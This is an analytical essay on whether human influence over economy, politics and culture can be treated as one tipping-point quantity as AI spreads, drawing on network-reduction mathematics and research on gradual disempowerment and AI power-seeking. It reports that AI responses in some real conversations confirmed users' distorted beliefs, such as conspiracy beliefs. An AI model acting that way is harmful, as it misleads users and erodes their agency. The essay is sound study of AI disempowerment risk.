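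The eigenvector weights do better in this case, but Kundu and colleagues found neither method better overall. In their tests, these weights gave smaller errors in the double-well, gene-regulation and mutual-help models and larger errors in the other two. Using them also gave a more accurate threshold in the mutual-help model, but not in the double-well model. The two methods agree for networks in which who influences whom is close to random. Laurence and colleagues found that a network's density and the evenness of its links each affect accuracy more than its size does.

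Both methods rely on a more general condition. Assuming that all sectors have similar neighbors amounts to replacing each A_ij with the incoming strength of i times the outgoing strength of j, divided by the total strength. The resulting matrix is built like a multiplication table, so it has rank one. Other matrices are sums of several such tables, and their rank is the smallest number of tables that add up to them. In the example, the best single table accounts for 83 percent of the sum of the squared entries, and two tables account for 99 percent.

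*Nonlinear Model Reduction of Complex Networks via Spectral Submanifolds* (2026) cites a 2024 *Nature Physics* paper on the low-rank hypothesis, the idea that a few tables are enough for most large networks. If the hypothesis holds for influence between sectors, a few weighted averages might replace hundreds of links. It would not justify using just one average, and the curvature of F and G would still cause errors.

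### When two sectors act together

So far, each sector has influenced others separately. But a bank might give its large loans to AI only when its regulator accepts this and its competitors are already doing it. Tiwari, Hens and Kundu (2026), in *Dimension Reduction of Higher-Order Dynamical Networks*, extended the reduction to networks in which nodes act only in pairs on a third. They weight each node by k, the number of such three-way interactions it takes part in, and obtain

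dx/dt = F(x) + DβH(x, x, x)

Here H is the joint effect of two nodes on a third, D is its strength, and β = ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩. The reduction again works best when all nodes have similar states.

Joint influence can turn a smooth change into an abrupt one. Let x be how far reliance on AI has spread, and suppose it fades at the rate x without support from others. If sectors persuade each other one at a time, as in a simple epidemic model, then dx/dt = −x + β(1 − x)x. The stable level is 1 − 1/β, which rises smoothly from zero once β exceeds 1. If persuasion takes two sectors at once, the last term becomes β(1 − x)x². Reliance on AI can then sustain itself only if β is at least 4, where its level is already 50 percent. Real sectors probably influence each other in both ways. *Resilience Beyond Pairwise Networks* (2026) develops a single equation for such mixtures and warns that adding another term is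 not enough. One reason is that a sector can have many links but take part in few three-way interactions, so the two kinds of influence need different weights.

### The best average may not give the best warning

These weights are meant to predict a network's state, and a warning may need different ones. In the earlier example of three sectors with the gene-regulation equation, the critical direction at the tipping point is 1 : 1 : 0.73, so sectors 1 and 2 move by the same amount and sector 3 moves about three quarters as far. Patterson and colleagues' rule uses the squared cosine of the angle between a measure's weights and the critical direction. By this rule, the plain mean captures 98 percent of the signal and the effective state only 58 percent. The effective state weights sector 3 so heavily that it picks up too much of that sector's own noise.

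This assumes equally strong, independent shocks, and the numbers would differ for other networks. But when all influences are positive and every sector is connected to the rest, all sectors move in the same direction as the network tips, so a plain mean will show some of the slowing. If sectors hardly influence each other, a single tipping sector has little effect on either kind of average.

### Starting from data alone

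An analyst who doesn't know the links can look for the critical direction in the data, usually starting with the covariance matrix, which contains each sector's variance and each pair's covariance. Its first principal component is the combination of sectors with the largest variance, for weights of a fixed total size, and that variance is the matrix's largest eigenvalue. Variance along the critical direction grows without limit near a fold, so the first principal component eventually points in that direction and its eigenvalue rises.

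But this can happen very late. Suppose business cycles affect all sectors strongly, with σ² = 4 and a recovery rate of 1 per month, so their variance, σ²/(2α), is 2. Shocks along the critical direction are much weaker, with σ² = 0.1. If recovery along that direction slows from 1 to 0.1 per month, its variance rises tenfold, but only from 0.05 to 0.5, and the largest eigenvalue stays at 2. The eigenvalue starts to rise only when recovery is 40 times as slow as at the beginning. By then, a system with a fold has covered more than 99.9 percent of the distance to its tipping point.

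Searching for the combination with the highest autocorrelation makes more sense, because autocorrelation doesn't depend on the strength of the shocks. In the example, the lag-1 autocorrelation is 0.37 for the business cycle and 0.90 for the critical direction once recovery has slowed to 0.1, so this search would find the right combination. If the business cycle lasted for years, as real ones do, the search might pick it instead.

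The search for the best combination of sectors, like the search for groups of sectors, needs separate data for testing the result. Even with 20 unrelated sectors and 100 observations that have no memory, the best combination will typically have an autocorrelation above 0.5.

The direction is useful in itself because it shows which sectors move together. *Foreseeing the future of mutualistic communities beyond collapse* tracks changes in the direction and size of an indicator in simulated networks of plants and pollinators. It also checks whether each network is approaching a fold or a point where it begins to oscillate. An equation of the form dx/dt = f(x) can't produce oscillations, so a reduction to one variable would miss them. Delays could make human influence oscillate, for example if firms rehired people only years after discovering they had delegated too much.

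### What a society would have to supply

According to the review *Network Resilience* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2020), predicting a network's resilience requires an accurate map of its links and a description of how its parts affect each other. For human influence, that description requires knowing F and G, without which even a perfectly measured β_eff has little meaning. A value of 2.375 is close to a fold in the gene-regulation equation, but in the mutual-help equation it is far below the value at which the scarce state appears, and the abundant state is in no danger of vanishing.

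One could estimate F by disturbing a single sector and timing its recovery while the others stayed the same, and G by watching how the others responded. Each would have to be measured at several levels to capture curvature, which creates a tipping point. *Robustness and resilience of dynamical networks in biology and epidemiology* (Proverbio, Katz and Giordano, 2025) reviews methods that need less information. They use only the structure of a network, such as which parts help or harm which others, to show that a property holds however strong those effects are. Such methods might rule out a tipping point or show that one is possible, but they could not measure how close it is.

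The links between sectors are just as hard to map. Many governments publish input–output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other, but purchases are a poor measure of influence. A hospital may spend a lot on electricity, but whether its power company uses AI has little effect on who makes the diagnoses. A medical regulator sells the hospital almost nothing, yet one of its rulings could change how every doctor works.

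Suppose the outgoing strengths estimated from purchases were 5, 2 and 1 for the three sectors, but the true strengths were 1, 2 and 5. β_eff would then appear to be 2.875 instead of 2.375. The gene-regulation equation has its fold at 2, so the margin of safety would look more than twice as large as it is.

The reduction leaves fewer quantities to measure, because twenty sectors have 380 possible influences on each other but β_eff requires only 20 incoming and 20 outgoing strengths. Measuring an outgoing strength still means disturbing one sector and observing all the others, and national shocks such as a new AI model would affect them at the same time. *Collapse of Resilience Patterns in Generalized Lotka-Volterra Dynamics and Beyond* (2016) includes a check that an analyst could run with the measured strengths. It compares the observed pair of x_eff and β_eff with the curve that the reduced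 equation predicts. In the three-sector network with the gene-regulation equation, the observed effective state is 1.89 and the curve gives 1.83. A larger gap would show that the reduction, or the assumed F and G, was wrong.

Finally, every sector needs the same kind of state on a comparable scale. Fallback capacity could be that state, but a bank might measure how many loans its officers assess correctly without AI, while a hospital measures how many patients its doctors treat in a day. If switching between such measures changed sector 3's state from 0.3 to 0.6 in the example, x_eff would rise from 0.5 to 0.69 without any change in what people could do. A common scale would fix this, but it would not establish whether the combined number can properly be called "human influence".

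## Is human influence one quantity at all?

One can average any set of numbers, even unrelated ones. The average behaves like a single state variable only if each part keeps the others from drifting, and nobody has shown that economic, political and cultural influence do this.

### How one number can stand for many

Each atom in a piece of iron acts like a tiny magnet. Above about 770 °C, heat keeps the atoms pointing in random directions, so their effects cancel. Below that temperature, neighboring atoms line up and the iron becomes magnetic. Physicists can tell which state the iron is in from the average alignment, called the magnetization, so the magnetization is an order parameter.

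A plain average doesn't always measure order. In manganese oxide at low temperatures, the magnetic moments of neighboring atoms point in opposite directions. They are as orderly as in iron, but they cancel, so the magnetization is zero. The order parameter is instead the difference between the magnetizations of the two opposing sets of atoms.

The physicist Hermann Haken used lasers to explain why one number can be enough to describe a system. Near the point where a laser starts to emit its beam, the light wave changes much more slowly than the atoms that produce it, so the atoms adjust to the light almost at once. Haken called this the slaving principle. The fast quantities follow the slow one, so knowing the slow one is enough to work out the rest.

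A simple model with assumed numbers applies this to human influence. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be how far economic, political and cultural influence are from their usual levels. Each would recover on its own with a recovery time of one year, but a loss in one also pulls down the other two with strength k:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + k(x₂ + x₃)

The equations for x₂ and x₃ have the same form. If all three are down by the same amount x, then dx/dt = −(1 − 2k)x. If the deviations add up to zero, as when one is up by 2 and the other two are each down by 1, then x₂ + x₃ = −x₁. Each deviation then shrinks at the faster rate 1 + k.

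| Strength of the links (k) | Recovery time of a shared fall | Recovery time of differences |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 year | 1 year |
| 0.25 | 2 years | 0.8 years |
| 0.45 | 10 years | 0.7 years |

With no links between the domains, the model has three separate quantities. At k = 0.5, a fall shared by all three domains no longer recovers. Just below that value, differences between the domains disappear within about a year while a shared fall lasts for a decade, so one number describes all three quite well. The same society could therefore have several kinds of influence far from a tipping point but only one near it.

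### What center-manifold theory guarantees

At a simple fold, one recovery rate reaches zero while all the others stay positive. Center-manifold theory guarantees that a curve then runs through the tipping point along the critical direction, the one whose recovery rate is zero. Nearby states move quickly to this curve and then slowly along it, and their position on the curve follows the one-variable equation of the fold. If human influence had such a tipping point, there would be one critical direction near it, however many state variables there were.

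This guarantee holds only close to the tipping point, and we can't tell from the theory how close. The curve can also bend, so the direction in which recovery is slowest today may not be the direction in which the system eventually tips. If two recovery rates reach zero together, there are two critical directions.

The theory also doesn't guarantee that anyone can measure the critical direction, or that it matches what people mean by influence. In the predator–prey model of Boerlijst and colleagues, the predators collapsed, but the critical direction lay almost entirely along the juvenile prey population. The critical direction for human influence might similarly be something like the number of trainees in a few professions.

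### The case for one quantity

Kulveit and colleagues expect states, markets and culture to weaken each other rather than act as checks and balances. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, a 2026 paper, takes this furthest. In its scenario for about 2049, human agency decays in all three systems at once, and elections continue after they have stopped mattering. Kulveit and colleagues' argument has three premises, which need separate tests.

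The first premise is that the links between systems transmit changes whether or not those changes serve human values. The tobacco industry used its money for decades to influence government policy and cultural attitudes, which shows that harm can spread from the economy to politics and culture. But governments later restricted tobacco advertising and smoking became less acceptable, so the links carried a correction too. If the links work this way, the premise alone doesn't establish that losses spread more easily than recoveries.

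The links also have to be strong. *Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a loop in which a culture that serves people badly produces bad politics, which produces bad economic regulation, which speeds up AI adoption, which damages culture further. If each of the four links passes on 80 percent of a loss, only 0.8⁴, or 41 percent, comes back to culture, and the loss dies out. The loop can sustain a loss only if the four fractions multiply to at least 1, so a single link that passes on nothing breaks it.

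The second premise is that using one system to correct another can shift the burden rather than remove it. If people lose their jobs to AI and the state supports them with payments, their purchasing power recovers. But the state no longer needs their taxes, and they depend on the state. Kulveit and colleagues see the same problem when a state regulates culture to protect people from AI-driven changes, because regulation gives the state power over how citizens understand the world. Strengthening democracy leaves the state more exposed to harmful changes in culture.

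Whether such a correction helps depends on its price. Take only economic influence e and political influence p, with a link of 0.6 in each direction. Payments add an extra pull of strength 1 that restores economic influence, and each point they restore costs h points of political influence:

de/dt = −e + 0.6p − e

dp/dt = −p + 0.6e + he

| Policy | Recovery time of the slowest deviation |
|---|---|
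| No payments | 2.5 years |
| Payments, h = 0.2 | 1.5 years |
| Payments, h = 2 | 6.5 years |
| Payments, h = 3 | No recovery |

Payments speed up recovery if h is below 1 and slow it down if h is above 1. Kulveit and colleagues argue for a high h by pointing to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can buy the loyalty of elites. But Norway was a working democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so h probably depends on the institutions a country already has.

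The payments also change the critical direction. Without them, economic and political influence are down by equal amounts during the slow recovery. With h = 2, economic influence is down by only a third of a point for each point of political influence. A purely economic measure's share of the signal then drops from 50 to about 10 percent under the squared-cosine rule of Patterson and colleagues, so incomes could look healthy while the slow loss continued in politics.

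The third premise is that the same incentives act on each system independently. AI companies resist regulation to protect future profits, states compete over AI for economic and military advantage, and some people try to reduce the stigma of romantic relationships with AI. This premise is the most plausible because all three are already happening, but it implies only that a common cause can reduce human influence in all three systems at once, not that human influence is one quantity. If the systems are otherwise unconnected, restoring human influence in one would do nothing for the other two.

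### Whose influence, and over what?

Formal definitions of power show how much any single number leaves to choice. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, define the power of one agent as its ability to achieve a range of goals. Their measure for an agent in state s is

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for being in the present state, V*(s) is the most total reward the agent can get from there, and γ is how much each later step counts compared with the one before. E is the average over many possible goals, each assigning different rewards to the states. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the present state, which the agent can't control.

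Suppose the agent can move in one step to any of n outcomes and stay there, and that rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1. Its best total is R(s) plus γ/(1 − γ) times the largest of n rewards. POWER leaves out R(s) and cancels the factor γ/(1 − γ), so it equals the expected largest reward, n/(n + 1). That is 1/2 with one outcome and 2/3 with two. But the result depends on which goals count. Turner and colleagues point out that if the only goal is to be in a state from which no other state is reachable, that state gives maximal POWER.

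*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) extends the idea to whole populations. It starts from the probability that a person attains each possible goal, discounted for delay. Someone who can choose among n goals and attain any of them for certain has log₂ n bits of power. If that choice shrinks from 100 goals to 10, power halves from 6.6 to 3.3 bits, whereas n/(n + 1) falls only from 0.99 to 0.91.

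That disagreement matters little for critical slowing down, because small deviations shrink at the same rate on either scale. The choice of how to combine people matters much more. For people who attain their goals for certain, the formula of Heitzig and Potham becomes

P = −log₂ Σ 1/N^ξ

The sum runs over all people, and a higher ξ gives more weight to those with the least power. For example, one society might have two people who can attain 1,000 and 10 goals, and another might have two who can attain 16 each. The unequal society scores higher with ξ = 1 (3.3 against 3.0), but the equal one scores higher with ξ = 2 (7.0 against 6.6). Heitzig and Potham derive their formula from explicit principles, one of which is that the total should rise when power moves from a stronger to a weaker person. These principles define what a fair total should reward, but they aren't evidence that the total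 has its own recovery rate.

### What 1.5 million conversations measured

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for disempowerment in real conversations. They call people situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A chat log rarely reveals someone's values, so the study mainly measured the potential for such distortions.

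The sample contained 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from December 12 to 19, 2025. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of distortion. More than 95 percent of its ratings were within one level of a human rating. This test is lenient, since a model that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

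The most common severe problem was the potential for distorted beliefs, at 0.076 percent of conversations. In these, the AI might, for example, confirm a user's belief in a conspiracy against them. The study found signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs and acted on them in 0.048 percent of conversations, and that they had acted against their own values in 0.018 percent. These are probably underestimates, because people who regret following advice may never return to tell the AI.

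The rates varied widely by subject. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some distortion, compared with about 5 percent in health and less than 1 percent in software development. Yet programming is where AI has taken over most of the work. Software would therefore rank as the field where people have lost the most influence if measured by decision share, but among those where they have lost the least if measured by this study's rates.

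An average over such different subjects can also change just because the mix of subjects changes. If 10 percent of all conversations shifted from software to relationships, the overall rate would rise by at least 0.7 percentage points, even if the rate within each subject stayed the same. In user-submitted feedback, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues don't know why, and the mix of users may have changed. Users also rated conversations with this potential more favorably than average, so asking people whether an AI helped them could give the opposite result.

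Sharma and colleagues' definition of disempowerment conflicts with other measures of influence. They don't count a lost skill as disempowering unless people need it to see the world accurately or to act on their values. By this definition, someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS has lost a fallback without becoming less empowered. A person can also see the world accurately, act on their own values and still have no say in what their government does. The study therefore measures something narrower than the structural loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe, although Sharma and colleagues argue that the two could be connected. If teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone, and the teams' output no longer reflects the people's values, more and more important work would drift away from those values.

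### When authority outlasts control

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) uses a single number for human agency, H, which runs from 0 (no meaningful agency) to 1 (strong influence). It defines agency as the practical ability to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and change the rules that govern AI. The paper calls H a shorthand rather than a calibrated scale, and H does not specify how influence is distributed among people or which decisions they can still contest.

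H measures effective influence because formal authority can survive without it. Kulveit and colleagues describe politicians who still pass the laws but rely on AI to advise them, draft the text and explain what existing law means. An index that counted elections and signatures would stay at its maximum even as these politicians lost effective influence. Combining formal and effective control into one score would make that loss look smaller, and the gap between the two might be the better warning.

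Sienicki and Sienicki also separate H from the probability of avoiding a permanent loss of agency. A society might still be able to recover when its H is low, or be about to lose that ability when its H is high.

### Would people push back?

Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that scenarios of gradual disempowerment include only feedbacks that make matters worse. People who lose their jobs to AI may organize, as the Luddites, English textile workers, did in 1811–1812 and Hollywood writers did in 2023. Their loss of economic influence would then raise their political influence.

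This reverses the sign of the link from economic influence (e) to political influence (p). Suppose losing a point of economic influence raises political influence by 0.6 points, while political influence still supports economic influence with strength 0.6. Deviations then die away with a recovery time of one year, just as they would without the links, although the two quantities oscillate as they recover. No combination of the two recovers more slowly, and strengthening both links doesn't bring a tipping point closer.

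Jedlička also doubts that AI will spread uniformly, because the European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions. If so, there may be one critical direction per country rather than one for humanity, and a loss in one country needn't spread to the rest.

The historical cases are weaker support than they seem. Jedlička notes that the Luddites' direct impact was often short-lived, and he treats such cases as analogies rather than predictions. Resistance shows that people react to a loss, not that they regain influence. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI surveillance to make protest less effective, so the link could change sign as AI improves. Nobody has measured that sign, which determines whether the domains can tip together.

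### An index, a common factor or an order parameter

A composite index is an average with weights someone has chosen. Sahoo proposes one for culture, the Cultural Human Influence Index. It combines the share of widely consumed works that people create, the share of selection and curation decisions that people make, how much people interact with each other rather than with AI, and cultural diversity. Each jurisdiction would set its own weights through citizens' assemblies.

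Two jurisdictions with identical data could report opposite trends if they weight the scores differently. Suppose the production score falls by 20 points, the interaction score rises by 10 and the other two stay the same. With weights of 0.5 for production and 0.1 for interaction, the index falls by 9 points. With those two weights swapped, it rises by 3. Sahoo sensibly proposes a review whenever any of the four scores falls too far, a trigger that doesn't depend on the weights.

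An index can give similar results under different weights without measuring a single quantity. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026) scores countries' legal powers against misinformation, with a weight of 5 for imprisonment, 3 for fines, 2 for removing content and 1 each for corrections and coverage. Equal weights gave the same overall regional pattern, although individual countries' scores could still change. That makes the index useful for comparing regions, but it combines different powers, such as fining and imprisoning people, into one score.

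A statistical common factor comes from the data instead. Psychologists found that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and many explain this with a general factor of intelligence. According to a passage quoted in *Investigating the Dimensionality of Early Numeracy*, any data in which all the correlations are positive will support a model with a general factor, whether or not one exists.

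*Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* describes three explanations for the positive correlations between cognitive test scores. The abilities may have a common cause, the tests may draw on overlapping sets of mental processes, or the abilities may improve one another as they develop. *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?* gives an example of the third explanation, in which vocabulary growth and abstract reasoning improve each other. Schmank, Goring and colleagues (2021) reanalyzed data from a standard intelligence test in *Investigating the Structure of Intelligence Using Latent Variable and Psychometric Network Modeling* and found that a common-factor model and a network of direct links both fitted adequately.

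The model with three domains shows why fit alone can't establish whether human influence is one quantity. If independent shocks of equal strength hit the domains, any two domains correlate at 0.33 when k = 0.25 and at 0.82 when k = 0.45, even without a common cause. Shared shocks could produce the same correlations in domains with no links. So could overlapping data, for example if AI's share of office work counted toward both the economic and political scores.

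Historical data have a similar problem. *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution* reports that productive farming, large groups, cities, political hierarchy and high wealth inequality often, though not always, occur together. A common factor for these features would rise with hierarchy and inequality, so a higher score could mean less influence for most people. Miranda and Freeman (2020), in *The two types of society*, found that 271 past societies fall into two broad types with five subgroups. Sorting societies by their features doesn't show whether they return to their type after a disturbance, so the two types may not be two stable states.

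An order parameter has to pass that further test. Its value must determine, at least approximately, what all the parts will do next.

### Three tests

The most direct test is whether the domains recover together after a shock to only one. The table shows the three-domain model two years after economic influence falls by three points.

| Links | Economic | Political | Cultural |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (k = 0) | −0.41 | 0 | 0 |
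| Moderate (k = 0.25) | −0.53 | −0.29 | −0.29 |
| Strong (k = 0.45) | −0.93 | −0.76 | −0.76 |

With strong links, the loss spreads until the domains are almost level, and then they recover slowly together. The shock must start in one domain, as a plant closure or a change in election law might. A new AI model affects all three domains at once, so a joint fall after its release would not be evidence that they are linked.

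Another test is whether the leading direction, the combination of domains that varies most, stays the same over time. In the model at k = 0.25, estimates from two periods with 20 independent observations each would typically differ by about 27° by chance, as much as payments with h = 2 turned the direction in the earlier example. With 200 observations per period, the chance difference falls to about 8°, so an analyst would need data from many countries or regions. A stable direction would still not prove that the domains are linked, because a common cause that always acts the same way also produces one.

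The most demanding test is whether one index predicts the response of every domain. The three-point economic loss and a shared loss of one point in each domain both lower the plain average by one point. If the average were an order parameter, the two cases should soon look alike. With strong links they do, since two years after the shared loss each domain is down by 0.82, close to the values in the table. Without links, each domain is down by 0.14 after the shared loss, but after the economic loss, economic influence is down by 0.41 and the others are not down at all. The average is still the same in both cases, so an index can predict its own future perfectly without predicting the individual domains.

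Some data for such tests already exist. *Inferring Stochastic Dynamics Reveals Atypicality and Irreversibility in Social Change* (2026) combines yearly figures on democracy, inequality and economic development for many countries and treats them as three separate state variables. An analyst could check whether one combination of the three predicts each of them as well as all three do together. The modern part of the data covers 1992 to 2022, so it ends before AI had taken over much work. The data also lack a measure of cultural influence, and a democracy score may not detect when a parliament still votes but no longer makes the actual decisions. Even if the domains were separate in those years, they could become one quantity later, because in the model this happens only as the links grow strong.
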